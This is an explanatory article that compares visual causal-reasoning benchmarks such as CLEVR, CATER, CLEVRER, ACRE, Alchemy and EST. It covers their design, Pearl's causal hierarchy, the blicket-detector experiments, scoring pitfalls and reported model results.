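# Comparing visual causal-reasoning benchmarks: what CLEVR, CATER, CLEVRER, ACRE, Alchemy and their successors test

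## Which benchmarks are compared, and what do the six columns mean?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. In a visual causal-reasoning benchmark, the system gets a picture, a video or a small simulated world, usually containing a few plain objects, and has to work out which object makes something happen, for example which ball knocked a cube off course or which block switches on a lamp. In some of these benchmarks the system only answers questions about a finished scene, while in others it can experiment.

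Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared visual causal-reasoning benchmarks in a table in *EST: Evaluating Scientific Thinking in Artificial Agents*, a paper they revised in 2023 as *Interactive Visual Reasoning under Uncertainty*. The table shows how their own test environment, called EST in the first version and IVRE in the revision, compares with earlier work. The 2022 table has rows for CLEVR, CLEVRER, CATER, ACRE, Alchemy and EST, and columns for task, size, format, temporal, interventional, belief and few-shot. The revision renames "interventional" to "interactive" and "belief" to "uncertainty", and adds a row for the benchmark CURI. The entries below come from the revision, with both headings given for the two renamed columns.

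| Benchmark | Task | Size | Format | Temporal | Interventional (2023: interactive) | Belief (2023: uncertainty) | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | question answering | 100,000 | image | no | no | no | no |
| CLEVRER | question answering | 20,000 | video | yes | no | no | no |
| CATER | classification | 5,500 | video | yes | no | no | no |
| ACRE | classification | 30,000 | image | yes | no | yes | yes |
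| Alchemy | game | – | image or symbols | yes | yes | yes | no |
| EST | game | – | image or symbols | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The size column counts scenarios, and the unit differs from row to row. CLEVR has 100,000 single images, while ACRE has 30,000 problems of ten images each, or 300,000 images in total. The two games have a dash because they generate new episodes on demand. An episode is one complete problem in which the hidden causal rule stays fixed. The other six columns each describe a kind of challenge.

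### The six benchmarks

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), the oldest of these benchmarks, pairs computer-generated still images with close to a million questions, such as "How many objects are either small cylinders or metal things?" A system can answer every question by locating, counting and comparing objects in the picture.

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) is a collection of five-second videos in which similar objects move and collide on a tabletop. Its roughly 300,000 questions cover what is in the video, what was responsible for an event, what will happen next, and what would have happened under some change, such as removing one object.

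*CATER* (Girdhar and Ramanan, 2019) borrows from the shell game, in which an operator hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles them. The system watches a video and picks labels from a fixed list to identify which movements took place, how they were combined over time, and which part of the table a small golden object called the snitch ended up in. The snitch may be hidden under a cone.

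*ACRE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses a machine that lights up when the right object is on it. In each problem, the system sees six context panels, which are images of finished trials. A trial is one placement of objects and its observed result. The system then sees four new sets of objects and must predict whether each would leave the machine on, off or impossible to determine.

*Alchemy*, by Wang, King and colleagues (2021), mostly at DeepMind, is a three-dimensional video game in which the player dips stones into potions to make them more valuable. The rules that link potions to stones are hidden. At the start of each episode, the game draws one of 167,424 possible sets of rules and keeps it for ten rounds of sixty seconds.

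EST reuses ACRE's machine but lets the system choose which objects to place on it. The few context panels shown at the start don't give enough information to identify all the causes. After each trial, the system must give its current answer about which objects are causes.

### Why everything is a coloured cube

Five of the six benchmarks share a look that began with CLEVR. They show cubes, spheres and cylinders on a bare surface, each in shiny metal or matte rubber and one of eight colours. CLEVRER, ACRE and EST keep all the objects the same size, so there are 48 possible combinations of shape, material and colour. CATER adds cones and the snitch. Alchemy uses stones, potions and a cauldron instead, but is based on related ideas.

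Johnson and colleagues criticised the tests of their day, which mostly asked questions about photographs. When a system got an answer wrong, nobody could tell whether it had failed to recognise an object, reasoned badly, or lacked common knowledge. Right answers were no easier to interpret. The researchers compared such systems to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching it. Similarly, if people mostly ask "What covers the ground?" about pictures with snow in them, a program can answer "snow" and usually be right without understanding the scene.

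Computer-generated scenes address several of these problems. The shapes are easy to recognise, so errors are more likely to come from the reasoning. The picture contains everything needed for the answer, so outside knowledge gives no advantage. The generating program records where each object is, so the designers can balance the answers and check that guessing from the wording doesn't work. Johnson and colleagues ran that check with a program that was given only the questions, without the images. It answered colour questions correctly about 12.5% of the time, the same as random guessing among eight colours.

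Later designers had similar complaints. Girdhar and Ramanan worried about video tests in which a model could identify swimming from a pool in the background, without following the movement. Zhang and colleagues wanted a test that was "light in visual recognition and heavy in causal induction", where causal induction means working out from a few observed cases the rule that produced them.

A scene that is easy for a person may still be hard for a program. In 2022 experiments by Xu and colleagues, one learning agent solved about 12% of EST problems when it received the scene as a list of facts, but fewer than 1% when it received the pixels. Simple pictures reduce the perceptual part of a task without removing it, so it is useful to also have a symbolic version of a benchmark, which sets the same task but gives the scene as facts or numbers. Alchemy and EST both have one. Testing with cubes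 also doesn't show whether a skill carries over to the real world. Johnson and colleagues warned that a program hand-built for the CLEVR universe might score well and be useless outside it, and they recommended using CLEVR together with other tests.

### The blicket machine

ACRE and EST take their central device from developmental psychology. *Detecting blickets* (Gopnik and Sobel, 2000) tested whether small children can learn that an object has a hidden causal power, and whether they then use that power to sort and name things. The children saw a box that lit up and played music when certain objects, called blickets, were on top of it. An assistant secretly controlled the box with a switch. Both the word and the power were made up so that no child could know the answer beforehand.

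The children were two, three and four years old. In one task, they saw an object labelled "blicket" set off the machine, watched other objects succeed or fail, and had to say which of those were blickets. In another, they heard the labels and had to predict which objects would set off the machine. Colour and shape could suggest the wrong object, but even the youngest children sometimes relied on causal power instead. In a further task, an object accompanied the machine's lighting up without causing it, and children rarely called the object a blicket because of that association. Some children misremembered what they had seen and reported that objects that looked alike had had the same effect.

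In 2001 Gopnik and Sobel, with Laura Schulz and Clark Glymour, used the machine to separate causation from frequency. Three- and four-year-olds saw block A light the machine alone, saw block B fail alone, and then twice saw the machine light with both on it. Block B had been on a lit machine in two trials out of three, and the children called it a blicket 41% of the time. In the comparison task B again had two successes in three, but it was alone on the machine each time, and the children called it a blicket 81.5% of the time. So the children were not just counting successes. In a follow-up, the machine was running with both blocks on it, and the experimenter asked the children to make it stop. When only A had worked by itself, they removed A and left B in place 75% of the time, though nobody had shown them that removing a block stops the machine.

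That last result explains much of the device's appeal to benchmark designers. A child who had only learned to associate a word with a light would have no reason to reach for one block over the other. Designers can also choose new blickets for every problem, so that neither memory nor general knowledge helps. In ACRE and EST the machine follows an OR rule, so one blicket is enough to light it however many other objects are present. Zhang and colleagues dropped the word "blicket" from their questions, so the system only has to predict the state of the machine.

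### Seeing, doing and imagining

Terms like "causal" and "interventional" cover several different abilities, and the usual way of separating them comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) arranges causal questions on three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. His short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* includes an example about a headache and an aspirin, which can illustrate all three levels with slight adaptation.

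If you hear that a colleague has just taken an aspirin, you can reasonably conclude that she has, or recently had, a headache. This is association, which means that one fact makes another more likely. It would be a bad guide to action, because someone who mistook it for cause and effect would avoid aspirin to avoid headaches.

Now you have the headache yourself and wonder whether an aspirin will cure it. That is a question about an intervention, which means setting something from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. People normally take aspirin because their heads hurt. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide who gets a pill, headaches no longer determine who takes one, and any remaining difference between those who got a pill and those who didn't is due to the pill or to chance.

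You take an aspirin for a headache, and an hour later the headache has gone. To tell whether the aspirin was the cause, you have to compare what happened with how the same evening would have gone without the pill. A counterfactual question like this is about how a case already observed would have gone if something in it had been different. Even a perfect trial on thousands of other people does not settle it, because your headache may have been one that was about to pass anyway.

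In symbols, the first level is P(y | x), the probability of y given that we see x. The second is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y given that we make x happen. The third is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have followed from x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred. Someone who can answer questions on a higher level has what is needed to answer those on the lower ones. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* includes a theorem showing that data from one level almost always leave questions on higher levels undetermined. Answering those questions requires assumptions about the mechanism or data from the higher level.

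The blicket machine can illustrate all three. "The machine tends to be lit when the red cube is on it" is an association. "Will it light if I put the red cube on by itself?" is about an intervention, and "Would it have stayed dark that time without the red cube?" is a counterfactual.

### The columns as questions

Xu and colleagues' headings are only one or two words long, so a reader needs slightly fuller definitions to apply them to another benchmark. A question can serve as a working definition for each heading.

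| Column | Question to put to a benchmark |
|---|---|
| Task | What does the system have to produce, and what earns it points? |
| Format | Does it receive still images, video, or the scene written out as symbols? |
| Temporal | Does the right answer depend on the order or timing of what the system sees? |
| Interventional | Does the system choose what happens next? |
| Belief | Must it hold an estimate of something uncertain and change that estimate as evidence comes in? |
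| Few-shot | Must it learn a new rule from a handful of examples? |

The first two columns are needed to interpret a score. ACRE has three possible answers in roughly equal numbers, so random guessing gets about a third of the queries right. A game has no such obvious baseline, so someone has to write a player that acts at random and measure its score.

"Temporal" covers a wide range. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023), a survey of sixteen benchmarks, separates properties visible in a single frame, such as size and position, from those that show only over time, such as velocity, and those that show only when objects interact, such as electric charge. Girdhar and Ramanan's comparison table has separate columns for the order of events, short-term reasoning and long-term reasoning.

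The interventional column is the easiest to misread, because a benchmark can contain questions about interventions without letting the system intervene. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) includes CLEVRER in its chapter on causal benchmarks, which covers only benchmarks with known answers about interventions or counterfactuals. Melnik and colleagues list CLEVRER as passive, because the system watches and cannot act. Both classifications are correct, but this column follows the second because it records whether the system chooses what happens next. Making that choice takes a separate skill, deciding which experiment would be worth doing.

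The belief column shows whether a benchmark requires a system to update its beliefs within a single episode. A belief here is a probability attached to a hypothesis, such as 0.7 that the red cube is a blicket, and updating means changing that probability as evidence arrives. A benchmark can involve uncertainty without requiring this. ACRE accepts "undetermined" as an answer, which rewards a system for recognising that the evidence is insufficient, but it presents all six context panels from the start. In EST, the system reports a number between 0 and 1 for every object after every trial, which shows how its beliefs change.

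"Few-shot" refers to the number of examples of the current rule, not the total amount of training. An ACRE system sees six panels for the current problem, but it may have trained on many other problems beforehand. CLEVR has no such rule to learn, because "left of" and "the same colour as" mean the same thing in all 70,000 training images.

Yi and colleagues published a different comparison table with CLEVRER, and three of its six columns were explanation, prediction and counterfactual. Xu and colleagues have no column for any of these, so their table doesn't show that CLEVRER has 37,253 third-level questions, the same kind as "Was it the aspirin?"

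## What do CLEVR and CATER test?

This comparison includes CLEVR and CATER because they test skills that causal problems depend on, although neither has a question about what caused an event. For example, working out which block lights a machine requires telling the blocks apart and remembering which one was on the machine when it lit up.

### How CLEVR generates a question

To make each CLEVR picture, a program picks three to ten objects at random and records the shape, size, colour, material and position of each, and which objects lie to the left or right of, in front of or behind which others. Graphics software then draws the picture from this record, called the scene graph. The spatial terms have exact meanings. For example, one object is "behind" another if it lies further along the camera's line of sight, measured on the ground.

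Each question also has an exact counterpart called a functional program, a series of simple operations that computes the answer from the scene graph. One example from Johnson and colleagues has a small brown cube at the front, a grey cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back. The question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?"

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take all objects in the scene | small brown cube, grey cylinder, large brown cube |
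| 2 | Keep the cylinders | grey cylinder |
| 3 | Check that exactly one is left | grey cylinder |
| 4 | Find everything behind it | large brown cube |
| 5 | Keep the cubes | large brown cube |
| 6 | Check that exactly one is left | large brown cube |
| 7 | Read off its colour | brown |

The checks in steps 3 and 6 filter out ambiguous questions and questions with a redundant part. If the scene had two cylinders, "the cylinder" would be ambiguous, and the generator would reject the question. If the scene had only one cube, "behind the cylinder" wouldn't be needed to identify the cube.

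CLEVR's questions come from 90 question families. Each family has one program with blanks for values such as a colour or a material, and about four English phrasings on average. Filling in the blanks produced 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are unique. The last operation in a question's program determines its type, such as counting or comparing, so testers can see which operations a system handles poorly.

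The example also contains a shortcut. Both cubes are brown, so a system could answer correctly by ignoring the cylinder and reporting the colour of either cube. Because a long question may need only a little reasoning, Johnson and colleagues worked out an "effective question" for each item, the shortest version of the program that still gives the correct answer. Here it is "What color is the cube?" When they tested systems on questions about an object's attributes, accuracy had little to do with the length of the full program, but it fell as the effective question got longer.

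### Guessing without the picture

If CLEVR's question generator kept every valid question, some answers would be far more common than others. For instance, few scenes contain a small purple metal cylinder, so the answer to "Is there a small purple metal cylinder?" would nearly always be "no". The generator therefore uses rejection sampling, discarding questions with over-represented answers until the answers within each question family are roughly equally common.

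To see how well this had worked, they tested two programs that never saw the pictures. One always gave the most common answer for the type of question. The other, an LSTM (a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time), learned to guess from the question's wording. On questions about an object's colour, size, material or shape, both did about as well as random guessing. On questions about whether something exists, the LSTM reached 60%, probably because a longer description such as "large red cube" is less likely to match anything. Counting questions were the hardest to balance, since a scene has at most ten objects and most questions concern only some of them. On these, the first program scored 35% and the LSTM 42%.

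The best system in the 2016 CLEVR paper got 52% of counting questions right, only ten points more than a program that wasn't given the images. On questions about whether two objects share an attribute, every system scored about 50%, no better than chance. The best system was fairly good at naming the colour or shape of a single object, but it couldn't compare two objects.

Unbalanced answers can distort a test's scores. *What do your logits know?* (2026) includes yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present in a CLEVR picture, and the correct answer is always "yes". As noise in the pictures increased, the models answered "no" more often, and accuracy dropped towards 0% instead of settling at 50%. The score partly reflected the models' tendency to answer "no" when the pictures were noisy.

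Johnson and colleagues also collected human answers to 5,500 test questions through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. Voting removes some individual mistakes, so this baseline is probably higher than the accuracy of a typical person working alone.

Even when the answers are balanced, a system can still learn patterns in how the pictures were generated. In another experiment, the researchers trained systems on pictures in which cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. They then swapped the two sets of colours. The best system's accuracy on the colours of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%. It had apparently learned which colours cubes came in and relied on that instead of the colours in the picture. Results like this support the researchers'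 warning that accuracy on CLEVR is not an end in itself.

### Where is the snitch?

In CATER, similar objects can rotate, slide, or move through the air to a new place. A cone can also cover a sphere, the golden snitch or a smaller cone. The covering cone can then only slide, carrying its contents with it, until it lifts off again.

Girdhar and Ramanan defined three tasks and rendered 5,500 videos of 300 frames for each, plus a second set of the same size with a moving camera. In the first task, the system gives a probability for each of 14 atomic actions, such as "a cone slides" or "a cube rotates". The second task covers pairs of these actions, with one before, during or after the other, which gives 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 combinations. Many are duplicates, since "A after B" means the same as "B before A". Removing them leaves 196 "before" pairs and 105 "during" pairs, or 301 classes.

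The third task is to find the snitch at the end of the video. The table is divided into a grid of 36 cells, and the system has to pick one. Suppose the columns are a to f and the rows 1 to 6, and the snitch starts in b2:

1. A small cone lands on the snitch in b2.
2. A large cone lands on the small cone.
3. The large cone slides to e4, taking the small cone and the snitch along.
4. The large cone lifts off and lands in a6.

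The last frame shows a small cone in e4, a large cone in a6 and no snitch. The right answer is e4, but the last frame alone isn't enough to determine this. In a different video that ends with the same frame, the small cone could have moved to e4 with nothing under it, while the large cone landed on the snitch and slid with it to a6. The right answer would then be a6.

A task requires temporal order if reordering the frames could change the answer or make it impossible to work out. Girdhar and Ramanan tested for this by comparing two ways of using networks that make predictions from short clips of a video. One method averaged the predictions, which gives the same result whatever order the clips are in. The other fed the clips to an LSTM in order. The results below are for a fixed camera.

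| Task | Measure | Random | Averaging | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 atomic actions, 32-frame clips | mean average precision | 56.2% | 98.8% | – |
| 301 pairs of actions, 32-frame clips | mean average precision | 19.5% | 44.2% | 53.4% |
| Snitch, single frames | accuracy | 2.8% | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| Snitch, 32-frame clips | accuracy | 2.8% | 28.8% | 45.5% |
| Snitch, 64-frame clips | accuracy | 2.8% | 57.4% | 60.2% |

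Mean average precision measures how well a system ranks the videos that contain an action above those that don't. Random scoring gives a high baseline of 56.2% on the first task because many of the actions are common.

The LSTM did better than averaging in most comparisons, but slightly worse on the snitch task with 16-frame clips. Its lead with 64-frame clips was small, probably because the video network took one frame in eight, so a single clip could span the whole video. The network could then use the order of events before any averaging.

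A method that averages predictions from a few frames reached 72.5% on Kinetics, a large collection of real footage that sorts human actions into 400 classes, but 14.1% on the snitch task, which has only 36 classes. Kinetics clips often contain clues to the action, such as the pool behind a swimmer, and CATER's designers removed such clues.

Even so, some snitch videos need little memory, because the snitch is in plain view at the end or stops moving early enough that many frames show its final position. Accuracy fell when the snitch kept moving until late in the video or ended up under a cone. Girdhar and Ramanan also tried a conventional tracker, which started from the snitch's true position and followed that patch of the image. It found the snitch in 33.9% of videos. Late movement hardly affected its accuracy, but a cone covering the snitch reduced it more than it did for the other methods.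 A single accuracy figure therefore combines easy videos with videos that are hard for at least two different reasons, and a designer interested in memory for hidden objects would do better to report the covered cases separately.

### What the answers and inputs let a score show

Xu and colleagues' table describes CLEVR as question answering and CATER as classification, but the tasks differ less than these labels suggest. CLEVR's questions have only 28 possible answers: eight colours, three shapes, two sizes, two materials, "yes", "no" and the numbers from zero to ten. The 2016 CLEVR systems picked their answers from a fixed list, as CATER's did.

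The variety of CLEVR's questions matters more. Each picture comes with about ten, and the system can't know in advance which objects will matter. In CATER's third task the question is always the same, so a system can learn to follow the snitch and ignore the other objects.

Two later studies suggest that this happens. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Visual Pretraining Help End-to-End Reasoning?*, compressed each frame into a few tokens, which are lists of numbers that a network uses to summarize the frame. One token per frame gave the best result on CATER, whereas ACRE needed four. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Unified Neural Architecture for Visual Recognition and Reasoning*, also got their best CATER result with one token. They trained a second network to read object positions from that token, and found that it encoded the snitch's position but did not accurately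 represent the positions of the other objects. A good snitch score is therefore weak evidence that a system accurately represents the rest of the scene.

Current vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and reply in words, are harder to score because their free-text replies have to be matched to the right answer. In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote new questions about CLEVR scenes and compared two ways of scoring the replies. Searching each reply for the correct string would have given one model 12.7% on counting, because that method can't match "three" with "3". A scorer that converted number words to digits gave the same model 98.7%.

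Testing whether a system follows the order of events requires a video rather than a single image, and a question whose answer depends on that order. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, checked the shell-game clips in the Perception Test, a benchmark of real recordings. Some of the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, so one frame could be enough to find the object. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the full set but 31% on clips with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, slightly below the one in three expected from guessing.

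Causal benchmarks can build on both CLEVR and CATER. CLEVR provides a complete record of each scene and a program that computes the right answer from it. A causal benchmark needs both, plus a way to compute what would happen if something in the scene changed, as CLEVRER's "what if" questions require. CATER adds hidden facts that persist over time and depend on the order of events. It also has a causal rule, since a sliding cone moves whatever is under it. But that rule is the same in every video, so a system can learn it in training, and the system never has to name the cone that moved the snitch.

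### Do they still separate strong systems?

Systems trained on CLEVR can now answer almost all of its questions correctly. The survey *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025) lists a score of 99.8% for NS-VQA, which combines neural networks for perception with explicit symbolic programs. *NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) reports 99.7% and 99.5% for two newer systems of the same general kind. These designs suit CLEVR because its attributes are known and its operations are well defined. ViperGPT, which also writes programs to answer questions but was not trained on CLEVR in this comparison, scored 36%.

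General-purpose models have come close without special training. In the same study, the vision-language model InternVL2.5 answered 90.3% of questions correctly. It scored 98.6% on comparing attributes, a task on which every system in 2016 performed at chance, but only 74.6% on counting. Kamali and Kordjamshidi's system used InternVL2.5 to judge individual objects and a program to combine the judgements, which raised accuracy on counting to 87.1%.

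In all these results, "without training" means that the experimenters didn't train the model on CLEVR, but the model's developers may have. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, note that benchmarks of CLEVR's generation use fixed, public test sets, while newer models are trained on huge collections of web data that outsiders can't inspect.

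New questions about the old scenes can still produce varied scores. On the questions in *VLM-UQBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.4% on existence, 88.0% on counting, 78.0% on attributes and 33.9% on relations between objects. The low score on relations may reflect the test's limits more than the model's spatial reasoning, because the model had little room to think and the scorer used only the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of each reply. On the original questions, a difference of a point or two between strong systems is no longer informative, although the counting questions may still reveal a weakness.

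CATER stayed difficult for longer than CLEVR. Sun and colleagues listed scores on the snitch task of 74.8%, 73.2% and 70.6% for earlier systems built around explicit representations of objects. Their own general network scored 70.1% when they first trained it to reconstruct missing parts of CATER videos, and 3.3%, barely above chance, when they didn't. Luo and colleagues' network scored 74.1% when they first trained it to detect objects, and 18.1% when they trained it only on the snitch task. In 2024, *Slot State Space Models* still used the task to compare network designs, and the one that represented objects separately scored highest by a large margin. So CATER did distinguish between systems trained for it, and much of what it measured was how well they had learned to see objects.

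The 2026 tests of leading vision-language models use simpler versions of the shell game than CATER does, so their results are not CATER scores. In Liu and Lee's VET-Bench, the objects are identical cups or face-down cards, and each video has five swaps. Every existing model they tested in early 2026 performed at about chance. Most could find the ball when nothing moved, but accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap. Some models described swaps that never happened.

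By November, *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had tested newer models on VET-Bench and on *MET-Bench* (2025), a shell game that shows each swap as a separate image. Models that had to answer immediately still did no better than chance. When they could reason in writing first, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol both did well on the short games. Claude did better than GPT-6 Sol on the short games with cups and cards, but it fell close to chance on the longer games, where GPT-6 Sol did much better.

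| Game (chance is 33.3%) | Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cups, 5 swaps | 96% | 84% |
| Cards, 5 swaps | 100% | 92% |
| Shells, 10 swaps | 97.6% | 99% |
| Cups, 16 swaps | 34% | 78% |
| Shells, 50 swaps | 40% | 97% |

Length matters because each swap builds on the result of the last. Ye and colleagues looked inside a small model they had trained to answer without written reasoning. Its attention layers combine information from different frames, and it needed roughly one more of them for every two swaps, so it ran out after about ten swaps. When they let each layer reuse its own earlier output, the model scored 99% on games of 50 swaps, although it had trained on no more than 30.

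CATER's snitch task doesn't isolate this difficulty, because its cones differ in size, colour and material, and a system can often recognise the right one by its appearance. Its videos are also all the same length. A shell game with identical cups and an adjustable number of swaps is now better for comparing strong models' memory for hidden objects.

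## What do CLEVRER's "why" and "what if" questions test?

In CLEVRER's videos, the familiar coloured shapes collide and change each other's paths. Most questions are still only about what the video shows, but the rest require reasoning about causes or about events that the video doesn't show.

Yi and colleagues made the videos with a physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move and collide. It started each scene with one moving object and then added others, each on course for a collision. Every simulation ran for seven seconds, but the video shows only the first five. The last two provide the answers to questions about what happens next. The program also recorded every event, meaning an object entering, an object leaving or two objects colliding.

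### One collision chain, four kinds of question

Suppose a video shows these events:

1. A red sphere rolls in from the left and hits a blue cube that is standing still.
2. The blue cube slides to the right and hits a green cylinder.
3. A purple sphere rolls from the front of the table to the back, across the spot where the blue cube used to be, and leaves without touching anything.
4. The video ends while the green cylinder is sliding towards a grey cube.

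| Type | Number in CLEVRER | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 219,918 | What colour is the object that hits the cylinder? | Blue |
| Explanatory | 33,811 | What is responsible for the collision between the blue cube and the cylinder? | The red sphere's entrance: yes. The purple sphere's presence: no. |
| Predictive | 14,298 | What will happen next? | The cylinder hits the grey cube: yes. The red sphere hits the grey cube: no. |
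| Counterfactual | 37,253 | Without the red sphere, what will happen? | The purple sphere hits the blue cube: yes. The blue cube hits the cylinder: no. |

Descriptive questions have one-word answers. The other types are multiple choice, and the system has to judge each option. Predictive questions have two options, while explanatory and counterfactual questions have up to four, several of which can be correct.

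The explanatory answers depend on an exact definition of "responsible". The events in a video form a graph, with an arrow from each event to the next one that involves the same object. Event A is responsible for event B if you can get from A to B by following the arrows. An object is responsible for an event if it takes part in that event or in any event responsible for it. In the example, the arrows lead from the red sphere's entrance to its collision with the blue cube, and then to the cube's collision with the cylinder, so the sphere is responsible for the second collision even though it isn't involved in it.

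This definition covers contact and order, but not whether the event would have happened anyway. Suppose the blue cube was already sliding towards the cylinder when the red sphere brushed against the cube, and the cube would have hit the cylinder without the sphere. The sphere would still be a correct answer to why the collision happened, even though the correct answer to what would happen without the sphere is that the cube would still hit the cylinder.

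*CLEVRER-Humans* (2023) reports that CLEVRER's responsibility labels also differ considerably from human judgements about the same kinds of events. Labels based on removing an object and seeing what changed differed even more, perhaps partly because the human judges had to say what was "responsible for" an event rather than what "caused" it. A score on the explanatory questions measures how well a system applies Yi and colleagues' rule, which only roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

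### Scoring options and scoring questions

For questions with several options, per-option accuracy is the share of options that a system judges correctly. Per-question accuracy is the share of questions for which the system judges every option correctly.

Scoring by option and scoring by question give very different results. One of the systems Yi and colleagues tested was MAC (V+), a version of a neural network that had done well on CLEVR. They adapted it to video and gave it the outline, colour, shape and material of every object. On counterfactual questions, it judged 63.5% of the options correctly but got only 25.1% of the questions completely right. If its errors had been independent, it would have got about 16% of four-option questions completely right. The actual figure is higher partly because some questions have fewer options.

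Per-option scores can make a weak system look better than it is, because random guessing gets half the options right. On predictive questions, a program that always gave the same answer scored 50.0% per option and 0.0% per question. On explanatory questions, a program given only the text got 59.7% of the options right, about the same as the 59.5% for the version of MAC that used the video without the added object information.

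MAC (V+) answered 86.4% of descriptive questions correctly, but only 25.1% of counterfactual questions. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since a descriptive question needs one correct answer and a counterfactual question may need four correct judgements. But even when each judgement is scored separately, the network's counterfactual accuracy is 63.5%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. It usually answered correctly about what happened in a video, but was poor at predicting what would have happened under different conditions.

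### How NS-DR answers a "what if" question

Yi and colleagues also built their own system, Neuro-Symbolic Dynamic Reasoning (NS-DR), which divides the work among four components. For the question "Without the red sphere, what will happen?", it would go through these steps:

1. The frame parser, an image network trained on 4,000 annotated frames, finds the objects in the video and labels their colour, shape and material.
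2. The question parser translates the question and each option into small programs. It learned to do this from 1,000 example programs.
3. The dynamics predictor, a network that has learned how objects move and collide, represents the scene as a graph of objects and the relations between them. It deletes the red sphere and its relations from the graph, then predicts how the remaining objects would move and which would collide.
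4. The program executor, a set of hand-written functions, checks whether the event in each option is among the predicted events.

For a predictive question, the dynamics predictor keeps all the objects and continues their motion past the end of the video. For an explanatory question, the executor looks up the ancestors of the event in question among the events the system found in the video.

The table gives accuracy per option and then per question, except for descriptive questions, which have a single score.

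| Question type | Random guessing | MAC (V+) | NS-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 29.2% | 86.4% | 88.1% |
| Explanatory | 50.1% / 8.1% | 70.5% / 22.3% | 87.6% / 79.6% |
| Predictive | 50.7% / 25.5% | 59.7% / 42.9% | 82.9% / 68.7% |
| Counterfactual | 50.1% / 10.3% | 63.5% / 25.1% | 74.1% / 42.2% |

NS-DR was only slightly better than MAC (V+) at describing videos, but much better at everything else. Its 79.6% on explanatory questions shows that it usually identified the right events. However, it didn't have to learn what responsibility means, because the programmers wrote the search for ancestors into the executor.

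The counterfactual score was the lowest because those questions require the longest predictions. A small error in an object's predicted path can turn a collision into a near miss, which changes later events. Yi and colleagues concluded that NS-DR needed a more stable and accurate dynamics predictor.

### Is intuitive physics enough?

When Zhang and colleagues introduced ACRE, they argued that earlier video benchmarks, including CLEVRER, relied too heavily on covariation, or how often a possible cause and an effect occur together. In their view, CLEVRER mainly requires intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how objects move and what happens when they collide. The causal part is then simple, because a system can learn to associate collisions with the changes of course that regularly follow them. They also cited research in which learning from covariation failed badly when things looked alike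 but worked differently. CLEVRER doesn't test for this problem, since the same laws of motion apply in every video.

Yi and colleagues say that predictive and counterfactual questions require a system to reason about events it hasn't seen. In the example, the purple sphere never touches the blue cube, so a list of the collisions in the video doesn't show that they would have collided without the red sphere. To work that out, a system has to keep the cube in its original place, leave the purple sphere's path unchanged and check whether they meet.

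Zhang and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest for explanatory questions, which a system can answer by listing the events in order and tracing them backwards. Predictive questions require the system to infer unseen events, but a good sense of how objects move is enough for that. Counterfactual questions also require intuitive physics, but the system has to apply it to a scene that differs from the one in the video. This takes more than associating collisions with changes in motion, whether or not it should also count as a test of intervention.

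As in CATER, a system can learn the causal rules in training and never has to discover a new one. A high score is evidence that it can apply familiar mechanics, but gives little evidence of whether it could work out which of several new objects makes a machine light up.

The reply also works only if removing the object changes something. *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (Ding, Hill and colleagues, 2020) found that about 47% of the counterfactual questions involve removing an object that never collided with anything. If the purple sphere never collided with anything, for example, the answer to "Without the purple sphere, what will happen?" is what happened in the video. About 45% of the remaining questions have options that a system can judge correctly by treating the question as descriptive.

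Together, these figures mean that a program with a perfect record of the video could ignore the removal and still get about 71% of the counterfactual questions right, far more than NS-DR's 42.2%. NS-DR probably lost many points by re-simulating scenes in which the removal changed nothing important. Ding and colleagues noted that recognising when a removal makes no difference takes some counterfactual reasoning. But a program that never considered the removal would get the same credit, so only the other 29% or so clearly test whether a system can work out a different course of events.

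### Later results

Ding and colleagues made this analysis while testing their system, Aloe. Aloe divides each frame into objects and represents each object as a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, then combines the objects from all the frames with the words of the question. During training, the researchers hid some of the objects and made the network fill them in from the rest of the video. Unlike NS-DR, Aloe had no hand-written rules for collisions or responsibility, and it learned the task from the correct answers without labels for the objects or programs for the questions.

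Aloe answered 94.0% of descriptive, 96.0% of explanatory, 87.5% of predictive and 75.6% of counterfactual questions correctly. With features from a regular grid of image patches in place of objects, its counterfactual score fell to 32.4%. With objects but without the training task of filling in hidden ones, the score was 68.7%.

A model that ignored the removal could score about 71%, so Aloe's overall counterfactual score of 75.6% doesn't show much by itself. Ding and colleagues therefore also tested Aloe on just the questions where this shortcut fails, and it got 59.8% of them right. This is much better evidence that the network had learned to reason about changed scenes, though it also shows that the overall score overstated how well it could do so.

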